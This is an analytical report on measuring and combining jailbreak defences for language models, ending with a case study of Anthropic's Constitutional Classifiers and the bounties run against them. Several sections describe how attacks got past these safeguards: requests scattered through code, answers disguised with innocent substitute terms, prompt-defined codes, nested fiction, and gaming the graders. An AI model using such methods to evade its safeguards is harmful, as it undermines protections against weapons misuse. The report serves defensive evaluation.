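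*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, recommends that companies publish more than a single price for breaking their safeguards. They would report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, including how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. They would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards, which would reveal any jailbreak tax (the performance lost because of the jailbreak).

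The report also calls for assessing each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards in a chat app, through a programming interface and on another company's platform. Requirements would become stricter as the model gave more help with biology, and companies would explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. Vetted researchers could use a version with looser restrictions, under extra oversight. The effort needed to break the public chat app would be a poor guide to the effort needed to break that version.

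GovAI's report sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine such results to judge whether a product is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. This is a better basis for a decision than one universal threshold, because a cost of a few hundred dollars might deter a curious teenager but not an organised group, which can also hire an expert. However, combining the results has the same risk as averaging success rates, since strong account checks could offset a filter that breaks in ten minutes. A level would be safer if it required a minimum on each measure as well as a good overall result.

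How well one developer's defences prevent misuse also depends on other developers' defences. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so if both could give equally useful help, the attacker only has to break the easier one. Protection also weakens over time, because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper, and people can cheaply strip refusal training from models whose weights they can download. In 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. It argues that strong safeguards on the best models can delay misuse for long enough to prepare other protections. If an open model will match a closed model's capability in six months, making the closed model ten times harder to break helps most during those six months.

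## Weighing protection against false refusals, and combining defences

A system that refuses every message stops every jailbreak, but it is useless. Any filter can lower its attack success rate by blocking more messages, so a low rate means little unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests the system refuses.

Even a small false-refusal rate affects many people, because harmless messages far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts. A filter that stops all 100 but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest turns away about 10,000 harmless messages, or a hundred for every attack.

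### Measuring the cost to ordinary users

The false-refusal rate is the number of harmless requests refused divided by the number sent, and it depends heavily on which requests the testers send. Many use XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and 200 similar prompts that are harmful. Systems usually refuse more of the harmless XSTest prompts than of everyday questions, so the rate on XSTest doesn't predict how often customers will be refused. In its entry on *XSTest*, Stanford AIMS Lab marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models well, though it can still expose a badly tuned defence.

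Testers also differ in what they count as a refusal, so their refusal rates are not always comparable. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed jailbreak defences for AI agents, had a judge model sort answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and counted both kinds of refusal. By that rule, the open model Llama 3.1 8B refused 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts with no added defence. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* counts rejected prompts instead, and reports a rate of 0% for its two newest models without a defence.

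A defence can also make answers worse without refusing, for example by paraphrasing away a detail that mattered. AlpacaEval measures answer quality by having a judge model compare a system's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. The score is how often the judge picks the tested system's answer, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. In *PANDAGUARD*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that some defences lowered answer quality by up to 25% on this test, and that token use rose to as much as about five times that of the undefended model. No defence was best on protection, quality and token use together.

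A test for false refusals needs tasks that a defence might wrongly block. Xu and colleagues tested five defences on mathematics and logic problems and found that most caused little loss of accuracy. Few such problems look dangerous, so this test would miss most false refusals.

Delay and computing use are easier to measure, but a defence that does well on one measure can do badly on another. In the same study, a safety reminder used 87 extra tokens and no extra memory. The classifier Llama Guard added less than a second but needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, while Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, added about 30 seconds. Running costs can decide whether a company keeps a defence, and were one reason Anthropic redesigned its classifiers.

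Refusals are quick, which makes an overcautious defence look efficient. With JBShield, a defence that monitors the model's internal activations, Llama took 11.0 seconds per XSTest prompt instead of 13.6, mainly because it refused most of them. A fairer test would compare delays only on prompts that the model answers both with and without the defence. A defence can also add more delay under attack. Mia and colleagues found that having the model check its own answer added less than a second on XSTest, but raised the average time from 122 seconds to 503 when they attacked an AI agent's planning.

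### Comparing defences at the same false-refusal rate

Most filters give each prompt a score and block those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more jailbreaks but also more harmless prompts. In this invented example, two filters screen the same 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreak attempts.

| Filter | Threshold | Harmless prompts refused | Jailbreaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
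| A, default setting | 0.5 | 80 | 6 |
| B, default setting | 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| A, less cautious | 0.8 | 10 | 30 |
| B, more cautious | 0.3 | 80 | 4 |

At the default settings, A lets through 6 jailbreaks and B lets through 15, but A also refuses eight times as many harmless prompts. If the developer raises A's threshold until it refuses only 10 harmless prompts, as B does, A lets through twice as many jailbreaks as B. If the developer instead makes B as cautious as A, B lets through 4 jailbreaks and A lets through 6. The default settings reflect how cautious each manufacturer was, so comparing the filters at those settings shows little about which is better at telling attacks from harmless requests.

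Real filters may rank differently at a 1% false-refusal rate than at an 8% rate, so the developer should compare them at the rate it would accept in its product. It should also measure that rate on harmless prompts that it didn't use to set the thresholds.

Some defences, such as paraphrasing or a fixed safety reminder, have no threshold to adjust. For these defences, the developer can only report both rates or look for two that happen to refuse about equally often.

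### Sixteen defences on Llama 3.1 8B

Mia and colleagues tested sixteen defences in September 2026 using two sets of prompts. The XSTest prompts contained no jailbreaks, so the success rate in that table is the share of plain harmful prompts that the system answered. For the jailbreak table, the team applied nine attacks to each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, an older collection, making 450 attempts. The table below combines results from both sets for the undefended model and the five defences with which the system answered no plain harmful prompts.

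| Defence | Plain harmful prompts answered (XSTest, 200 prompts) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest, 250 prompts) | Answer quality (same 250 prompts) | Successful jailbreaks (AdvBench, 450 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 34.0% |
| Goal Prioritization | 0% | 17.6% | 63.2% | 6.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 46.8% | 56.3% | 21.1% |
| JBShield | 0% | 87.6% | 32.2% | 3.6% |
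| Robust Aligned | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The five defences could improve little on the plain prompts, because the undefended model answered only about five of them. Four of the five refused nearly half or more of the harmless prompts, and Goal Prioritization refused about twice as many as the undefended model. Erase-and-Check makes a particularly poor trade-off, because jailbreaks still succeeded against it 21.1% of the time. Robust Aligned refused every harmless prompt in XSTest, yet 24% of requests disguised as code still got through it.

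Only Prompt Guard behaved like a system that refuses everything, but that result probably depends on the version or the settings. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Prompt Guard 2 (a newer version) and a second filter together rejected only 3 of the same 250 harmless prompts. The false refusal rate also depends on the protected model. Erase-and-Check refused 46.8% of harmless prompts on Llama but 2.8% on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

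SafeProbing and SafeDecoding have the same false-refusal rate in the survey, 6.4%, and nearly the same answer quality. SafeProbing, which checks for signs of danger while the model is writing its answer, let through 23 of the 450 jailbreak attempts. SafeDecoding, which steers the model's choice of words, let through 79. This comparison is much better evidence for SafeProbing than one with a defence that refuses more or less often, although nobody designed an attack specifically against SafeProbing.

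Aligner cut successful jailbreaks from 34.0% to 4.2%, but it raised the share of plain harmful prompts that the system answered from 2.5% to 23.8%. That rise is larger than any single-message increase in the audit by Pratap and colleagues. Aligner rewrites answers, so it may have turned some refusals into harmful help. Comparing the answers before and after rewriting would show whether it did. The share of plain harmful prompts answered barely changed on Qwen3.5-4B, from 3.7% to 4.1%, so the problem may be specific to how Aligner handles Llama's refusals.

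### Combining defences across stages

Developers usually combine several defences because no single one stops every class of attack without unacceptable drawbacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, two researchers at the National University of Singapore tested which combinations work best against attackers who send a single message and see only the reply.

The researchers first tried 19 attacks on six undefended models. They gave similar attacks the same number of tries per request, between 5 and 80, and counted an attack as successful on a request if any try worked. They kept five. Two rely on machine-made text, and a third adds an instruction not to use refusal language. SequentialBreak hides the harmful request in a series of harmless ones, and ReNeLLM uses a second model to reword the request and place it inside another task. The researchers dropped role-play attacks, which did worse than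 plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

They sorted 15 defences into input guards, which block prompts, input modifications, which change prompts, and output guards, which read the question and answer together. Within each stage, they measured how combinations affected answer quality and kept the best four of each size. Only these faced attacks, on the older models Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The researchers then joined the best combinations from different stages. For each one, they calculated:

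average cut = average over the attacks of (success rate before − success rate after) ÷ success rate before

| Combination | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
| Input: Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% | 0.2 s |
| Output: Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% | 0.1 s |
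| The two previous pairs together | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.5 s |
| Input pair with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, safety reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.2 s |

Combining defences within a stage had diminishing returns. As output guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard cut attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% separately and by 83.7% together, but adding a third guard raised this only to 84.6%. Among input modifications, adding examples of refusals and then a safety reminder cut attack success by 30.5%, compared with 21.9% in the reverse order, but lowered answer quality more.

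The method probably missed some good combinations. Combinations that reduced quality too much were never tested against attacks, even though some might have protected very well. Defences that were mediocre alone were never combined, though some might have worked well together. Because the researchers selected attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, they may also have dropped some that are weak against those models but good at getting past filters.

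The three combinations the researchers recommended also worked on newer models. The largest stopped every attack on GPT-5.4 mini and cut attack success on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by an average of 96.3%. However, it refused about 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the input pair with WildGuard refused 1.2%. The researchers attribute the refusals to extreme borderline cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card.

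AlpacaEval gave the opposite ranking. The input pair lowered answer quality by 6.3% on GPT-5.4 mini and 10.1% on Gemini, while the largest combination changed it by +1.4% and −0.5%, respectively. Which defence seems gentler on users therefore depends on whether a developer measures false refusals or answer quality.

Because the system with the extra layers also refuses more harmless prompts, some of its extra protection may come from greater caution rather than from the layers. The researchers could test this by making the input pair cautious enough to refuse 8% of the harmless prompts too, and then attacking both systems again.

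### When layers fail together

If one layer misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 1% will get past both. The correct calculation is:

share that passes both = share that passes the first × share of those that also passes the second

Multiplying the two overall miss rates is valid only if the second layer does as well on the attacks that passed the first as it does on all attacks. In other words, the misses have to be independent. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through. If they never miss the same one, nothing does. For miss rates *a* and *b* whose misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share is:

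*ab* + *ρ* √(*a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*))

With both miss rates at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get through, more than five times what multiplication predicts.

Two layers' misses can be correlated just because both layers are weak against the same attack class. Suppose half of all attempts are role-play and half are encoding, and two filters each miss 2% of the role-play and 18% of the encoding. Even if their misses are independent within each class, 0.04% of role-play and 3.24% of encoding pass both, an average of 1.64%. Replacing one of them with a filter that misses 18% of role-play and 2% of encoding lets only 0.36% of each class through. All three filters miss 10% on average, so their averages don't show that the second pair is better.

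In the CASCADE results on Vicuna, SequentialBreak succeeded on 19% of requests against the input pair with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 56% against the output pair, and 20% against both. The output pair added no measurable protection to the input pair, and the one-point rise must be random variation, since adding a guard cannot let more attacks through. If the two pairs had missed attacks independently, the combined rate would have been about 11%, and probably lower, because each request got 36 tries and a jailbreak had to pass both pairs on the same try. On GPT-3.5, the combined rate was 16% against a predicted 12%, a difference that could be chance.

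The same layers complemented each other against ReNeLLM. The attack succeeded on 48% of requests to Vicuna with only the input pair in place, 11% with only the output pair, and 4% with both. If the layers worked independently, about 6% would be expected to succeed, after allowing for requests that failed even without a defence.

The same contrast is clearer on the newer Gemini model. Going from two guards to the largest combination, which has six components, cut ReNeLLM's success rate from 57% to 0%, but SequentialBreak's went from 14% to 16.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The four extra components wouldn't help a developer worried about SequentialBreak, who should look for a guard that handles this attack differently.

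Results for single defences can suggest promising pairs. In tests by Xu and colleagues on the open model Mistral, Llama Guard reduced the success of an attack by 87% when the attack translated requests into other languages, but by only 25% when it was PAIR, in which another model refines the prompt. A guard that reads Mistral's internal activations reduced the success of the translation attack by 20% and of PAIR by 96%. The two guards are worth testing together, though these results can't show how many attacks would get past both.

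If either of two filters can block a prompt, their combined false-refusal rate is the sum of their individual rates minus the share of harmless prompts that both block. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless prompts will therefore block between 1% and 2% together. A developer wants filters that miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless prompts.

An adaptive attacker will look for prompts that all the layers miss, so layers that fail independently on fixed attacks may not do so against that attacker. The layered defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested, for example, performed much worse against an adaptive attacker than against fixed prompts. None of the attacks in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* was tailored to the combination it faced, so even the 97.4% cut is an optimistic estimate of protection against a determined attacker.

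### Single scores and their alternatives

Researchers have proposed several ways to present these measures together. Security Cube, an evaluation framework by Xu and colleagues, reports protection, usefulness and overhead separately for each defence. It measures protection as the percentage reduction in attack success, as in the CASCADE study. This makes defences tested on different models look comparable, but a 90% reduction could mean a fall from 95% to 9.5% or from 10% to 1%.

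Averaging such percentages can hide a large difference. On GPT-5.4 mini, the input and output pairs together cut attack success by an average of 92.3%, and the input pair with WildGuard cut it by 90.4%. Out of 1,000 combinations of request and attack, 3 succeeded against the first system and 44 against the second. The first system's average was low mainly because of one attack that had succeeded on only 4 of 200 requests without a defence. It still succeeded once against the first system, which counted as a 75% cut and had the same weight in the average as the cut for an attack that had succeeded 148 times without a defence.

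Mia and colleagues combined security, answer quality and efficiency into one score. For Llama, the undefended model ranked second out of 17, although jailbreaks succeeded against it 34% of the time. The score includes results on plain harmful prompts but not on jailbreaks. It also counts false refusals three times, once directly, once as part of overall accuracy and once through the lower quality of refused answers. Each measure is rescaled between the best and worst systems in the comparison, so removing one very slow defence would change the scores of all the others.

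The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 2026). The index is based on five evaluations, one of which tests common jailbreak techniques. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias.

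Suppose such a score were a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests and one-third on answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 67. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 72% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would a model that refused 88% and answered 94%. The second model answers twelve times as many harmful requests as the first but refuses about a fifth as many harmless ones. A hospital and a weapons laboratory would probably not choose the same model.

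HiveTrace, which ranks filters, uses the harmonic mean instead:

score = 2 × harmful share caught × harmless share passed ÷ (harmful share caught + harmless share passed)

A filter that blocks everything scores zero by this formula. The two models above would score 83 and 91, so models that tie under one formula can score differently under another.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open models without separate safety filters. These setups match what someone trying to misuse the models would encounter. However, an open model's score doesn't show how safe a company's product would be if it combined that model with a filter.

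A table without an overall score does not require weighting the measures against each other. It excludes any defence that another matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. This rule leaves eight of the 17 systems in the survey's Llama results when applied to jailbreak success, false refusals and answer quality.

| Defence | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused | Answer quality |
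|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Eval | 17.8% | 5.2% | 77.5% |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6% | 6.4% | 75.2% |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 74.6% |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 75.3% |
| Aligner | 4.2% | 16.4% | 44.8% |
| Intention Analysis | 4.2% | 32.4% | 69.2% |
| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% | 47.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The undefended model drops out because Self-Eval, in which the model checks its own answer, beats it on all three measures. A developer that accepts at most 10% false refusals on XSTest has three options left, of which SafeProbing is clearly the strongest against jailbreaks. SafeDecoding remains in the table only because its answer quality is 0.6 points higher, a difference that may be due to chance.

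The table still includes at least one useless option, Prompt Guard, because it has a perfect record against jailbreaks. Comparing defences on more measures tends to make the table longer. Including response time, for example, would bring back three more defences, among them JBShield, which is fast because it refuses so much.

The average over nine attacks can also hide a type of attack that the defence does little to stop. SafeDecoding halved the average attack success rate, but DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction, succeeded 44% of the time with the defence and 42% without it.

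For AI agents, success rates based on the final answer leave out what the agent did before answering. When Mia and colleagues attacked an agent's planning, Self-Eval cut harmful final answers to 0%, but 94% of the plans were still judged unsafe. An agent that can send emails or run code may do harm before its final answer is checked.

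## A worked comparison: successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published test results for six versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, two in a 2025 paper and four in a 2026 follow-up. In most of these tests, the attackers were people who could adapt to the defence. The results are therefore a good test case for the methods described so far, although Anthropic kept changing the tests along with the classifiers.

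### How the first classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues begin with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each item on the list. The team then adds variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train two classifiers on the results, along with ordinary harmless prompts to limit false refusals.

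The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. By then the user has already seen the earlier text, so the team checked how often the system stopped too late. In 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the answer included harmful details before the output classifier cut it off.

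Because the output classifier never sees the prompt, an attacker can define a code in the prompt and have the model answer in it. Sharma and colleagues foresaw this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code. The defence then depends on the input classifier recognising such prompts.

### A bounty, an automated test and a public challenge

The 2025 paper describes two systems whose results are easily confused. The first was a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to use a single strategy to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each answer was scored against a list of expected details, and it counted if it scored at least half as well as answers from a model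 without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to release.

In some of the best reports, participants exploited the grading more than the classifiers. They reworded questions to sound harmless, or got very long answers that earned points by their length. The questions also differed greatly in difficulty, with more than 30 reports succeeding on the easiest and only four on the hardest, so replacing a few questions could change the result of a test like this considerably.

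The second system used smaller classifiers and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, while using 23.7% more compute and raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounted to 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, too few to be statistically significant. The 4.4% figure is probably a little too low, because the team used its collection of jailbreaks to choose the classifiers' thresholds, and all of the attacks were static.

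In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a strategy that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic reported that 339 participants passed at least one question and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on the challenge. They had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

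Participants found no universal jailbreaks in the bounty and one in the public challenge. That does not show that the prototype was stronger, because a difference of one could easily be luck, and both the questions and the feedback had changed. In its summary of the 2026 work, Anthropic says that a "bug bounty program" turned up one universal jailbreak, apparently meaning the public challenge, since the original bounty turned up none.

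### Two kinds of attack that got past the older design

Anthropic's researchers kept testing the older design and found a weakness in each classifier. A reconstruction attack gets past the input classifier by scattering the pieces of a request through other material, such as computer code. An output-obfuscation attack gets past the output classifier by disguising the answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. An attacker can combine the two to get past both classifiers.

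Both weaknesses predate the later versions. Ciphers and innocent substitutes for dangerous words were already among the most successful strategies in the public challenge, eleven months before the second paper.

Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks of this sort made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, but anyone could have understood those disguised answers without the prompt. They do not report how much accuracy drops with codes that make sense only alongside the prompt. A classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer should be best at catching those codes.

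### Judging the answer together with its prompt

The 2026 paper replaces the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. The classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time using the whole conversation as context. If the prompt has established that a flavouring stands for a chemical, the classifier can interpret the answer accordingly. It can also catch reconstruction attacks that it missed in the prompt. While answering, the model often reassembles the hidden request in a form that looks like a cipher, which the classifier is trained to block.

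The comparison between the older design and the exchange classifier is the cleanest in the series. The team trained both in the same way and set their thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The exchange classifier could see the prompt, but the systems also differed in two other ways. They protected different Claude models, and the exchange system used a larger model to read the answers, which is why it takes about 50% more compute to run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a more capable model. A larger output classifier that couldn't see the prompt would have been a useful control.

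The replacement may also have lost some protection. An attacker could influence the old output classifier only through what the model wrote, but the exchange classifier also reads the attacker's own words, so text aimed at it might mislead it. Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer could keep an output classifier alongside the exchange classifier, but they tested the exchange classifier alone. They don't report replaying attacks that had failed against the old pair, so we can't tell from their results whether any now succeed.

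### The cascade and the activation probes

To reduce compute, the team next built a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier that decides whether to block. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final system, a probe takes the place of the small classifier. It computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations, at almost no extra cost. During training, the team averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm, and gives most weight to the tokens that look most harmful. Otherwise the probe would learn to distrust the innocent opening sentences of harmful answers. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the larger classifier, and the system then combines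 both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If running the larger classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the small classifier takes about 0.33. The cascade runs the small classifier on every exchange and the larger one on 10% of them, so it averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. If the probe takes no extra compute, the final system averages 0.055 units, about an eighth of the cascade's average, which matches the reduction the paper reports. According to Anthropic, the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

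The probe also seems to make different mistakes from the larger classifier. The team tested both on about 7,000 saved exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as the larger classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, which is useful when combining defences. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The 2025 classifiers had a similar drawback, wrongly refusing people more often when they asked about chemistry.

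A cascade is weaker than two filters that can each block an exchange, because the larger classifier never sees what the first stage ignores. If the first stage fails to pass on a share *m* of attacks, and the larger classifier misses a share *n* of the rest, then:

share of attacks that succeed = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *n*

With *m* at 2% and *n* at 3%, about 4.9% of attacks succeed, more than either stage misses alone. An attacker who learns to fool the probe doesn't have to fool the classifier behind it. Switching from a classifier that reads everything to a cascade could therefore let through attacks that were previously blocked, although on the saved exchanges the gain from combining the scores outweighed this loss.

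### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on each of the four systems, with eight questions about the same kinds of weapons as in 2025. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. In the table, a universal attack is one that got answers to all eight.

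| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

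The abstract published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same main results for the final system as the preprint: 0.05% of traffic refused, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, and a fortyfold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier. The preprint also reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a 0.036% refusal rate for the cascade.

The cascade's zero covers only its bounty. The paper mentions only in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. It reports no such expert attack on the final system, so the zero in the last row may reflect who was attacking. The 2025 bounty and the cascade's bounty had also ended without a universal jailbreak, although *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the final system's result as the first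 time Anthropic's methods had achieved zero.

The change in refusals also depends on which earlier system is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals measured in 2025 for a system that covered only chemical weapons. The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the older design in the table, and higher than the cascade's. These rates come from different models and periods and include correct refusals as well as false ones, so small differences between them mean little.

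Discovery times don't clearly rank the four systems. By their own estimates, participants took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in the older design. The only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the single one in the final system took 30. These figures leave out the time spent by people who tried and failed. When everyone's time is counted, the final system had one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours, but the paper gives no such total for the other three systems.

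Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four. But when only one vulnerability was found, the minimum is the time it took to find it. The first of 13 vulnerabilities will usually be found much sooner than a single one, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

### How much of the improvement could be luck

The rate of vulnerabilities fell by about half with the exchange classifier and by almost three-quarters with the final system. But these rates come from very few events, and the paper doesn't test whether the differences are larger than luck would produce. If two systems are equally weak, each vulnerability should turn up in either one in proportion to its share of the queries. With *n* vulnerabilities in total, a share *s* of the queries going to the newer system, and *k* vulnerabilities found there:

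chance of *k* or fewer in the newer system = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *s*^*i* (1 − *s*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

For the older design and the exchange classifier, *n* is 15, *s* is 226 ÷ 921 (24.5%) and *k* is 2, which gives a chance of about 25%.

| Comparison | Vulnerabilities | Chance of a split at least this favourable if the systems are equally weak |
|---|---|---|
| Older design and exchange classifier | 13 and 2 | 25% |
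| Older design and cascade | 13 and 5 | 11% |
| Older design and final system | 13 and 1 | 15% |
| Cascade and final system | 5 and 1 | 51% |
| Older design and all three newer systems | 13 and 8 | 4.5% |

Taken individually, none of the newer systems is clearly better than the older design. The evidence is stronger when they are combined, which is reasonable because all three judge the answer with its prompt. Even so, 4.5% is weak evidence for a comparison chosen after seeing the results. The calculation also treats the vulnerabilities as independent. If one skilled participant found several of the 13 with variations on one idea, the evidence is weaker still.

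Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the final system is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The 95% upper limit is about 0.024 per thousand queries, higher than the rate measured for the older design. The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence of improvement. If the final system had been as vulnerable to universal jailbreaks as the older design, there would still have been about a 37% chance of finding none in that many queries.

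More testing could show whether the difference is just luck. If the final system had faced 695,000 queries, as many as the older design, and its rate had stayed the same, testers would have found three or four vulnerabilities, compared with 13 in the older design. A split of 13 to 3 or 13 to 4 would happen by luck only 1% to 2.5% of the time.

The evidence that the system now uses less compute is much stronger, because the saving follows from how much traffic each classifier has to read. Read cautiously, the table suggests that Anthropic cut the compute its classifiers use by more than 95%, with no sign that they became easier to break.

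### What else changed between the tests

The protected model changed along with the classifiers, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design to Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and the cascade, and then to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final system. Cunningham and colleagues do not think the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 affected the comparison much, because the 2025 paper found that the classifiers provide most of the protection. In that paper, a sample of prompts from the bounty succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training, 14% against ordinary Claude and 0.5% with both classifiers in place.

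That supports their view as far as refusals go. But a newer model may also answer disguised questions better, so more of its answers would reach the required level of detail. This would make the later systems look weaker than they are.

Anthropic also changed the bounty before testing the cascade and kept the new terms for the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions, which matters because some questions are much easier than others. It also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The higher reward and the sample questions should have helped attackers, so they can't explain the lower rates.

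Other changes could explain part of the fall. Participants no longer used up credits when they sent queries, which probably encouraged them to send more. They may then have put less thought into each one, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries even if the classifiers were no stronger. Anthropic also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so participants had less reason to report one that worked on six.

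The query count also depends on the classifiers. The team counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the programme for something else. A system that blocks more readily will put more participants above that threshold, which adds queries to the denominator and lowers the measured rate.

Testing just the older design and the final system side by side, with the same participants and protected model, would avoid most of these problems.

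### Which attack classes became harder

The published counts do not separate the 13 vulnerabilities into reconstruction attacks, attacks that disguised the answer, and others, nor do they classify the eight found in the newer systems. There is good reason to expect an exchange classifier to stop more reconstruction and obfuscation attacks, and some evidence that high-risk attacks became rarer overall, but no measurement shows whether the decline came from stopping those two classes. Neither class counts as solved under this report's definition.

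The 2026 paper gives no separate result for role-play, which was also among the successful strategies in the public challenge, or for requests spread over several turns, which participants tried in the 2025 bounty. None of the successful attacks in that bounty used many-shot jailbreaking, which shows the model a long series of examples of compliance, or the widely shared "God-Mode" prompt. This suggests that the first classifiers handled both well, but a developer would still have to test each new version against them.

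Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests to check whether a new system has become especially vulnerable to one type of jailbreak "despite appearing better overall". Anthropic has most of what it needs for such a test. It could sort the 7,000 saved exchanges by mechanism, run them through all four systems, and publish the number of fixed and newly broken cases for each mechanism. It could also replay the 13 old vulnerabilities on the final system and the eight newer ones on the older design. Each replay would favour the system the attack was not written for, but the replays would show whether the two known weaknesses had been fixed.

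### Later evidence from deployed Claude models

Within weeks of the second paper, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that its automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, had found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's deployed classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The jailbreaks worked on biological questions that the search had not used. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist attackers with better tools. The institute did not compare versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so its result doesn't show that the newer design is weaker than the older one.

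Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, extended the approach to cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's system card, when its classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. CNAS, citing the same card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. FAR.AI's fixed attacks, by contrast, produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

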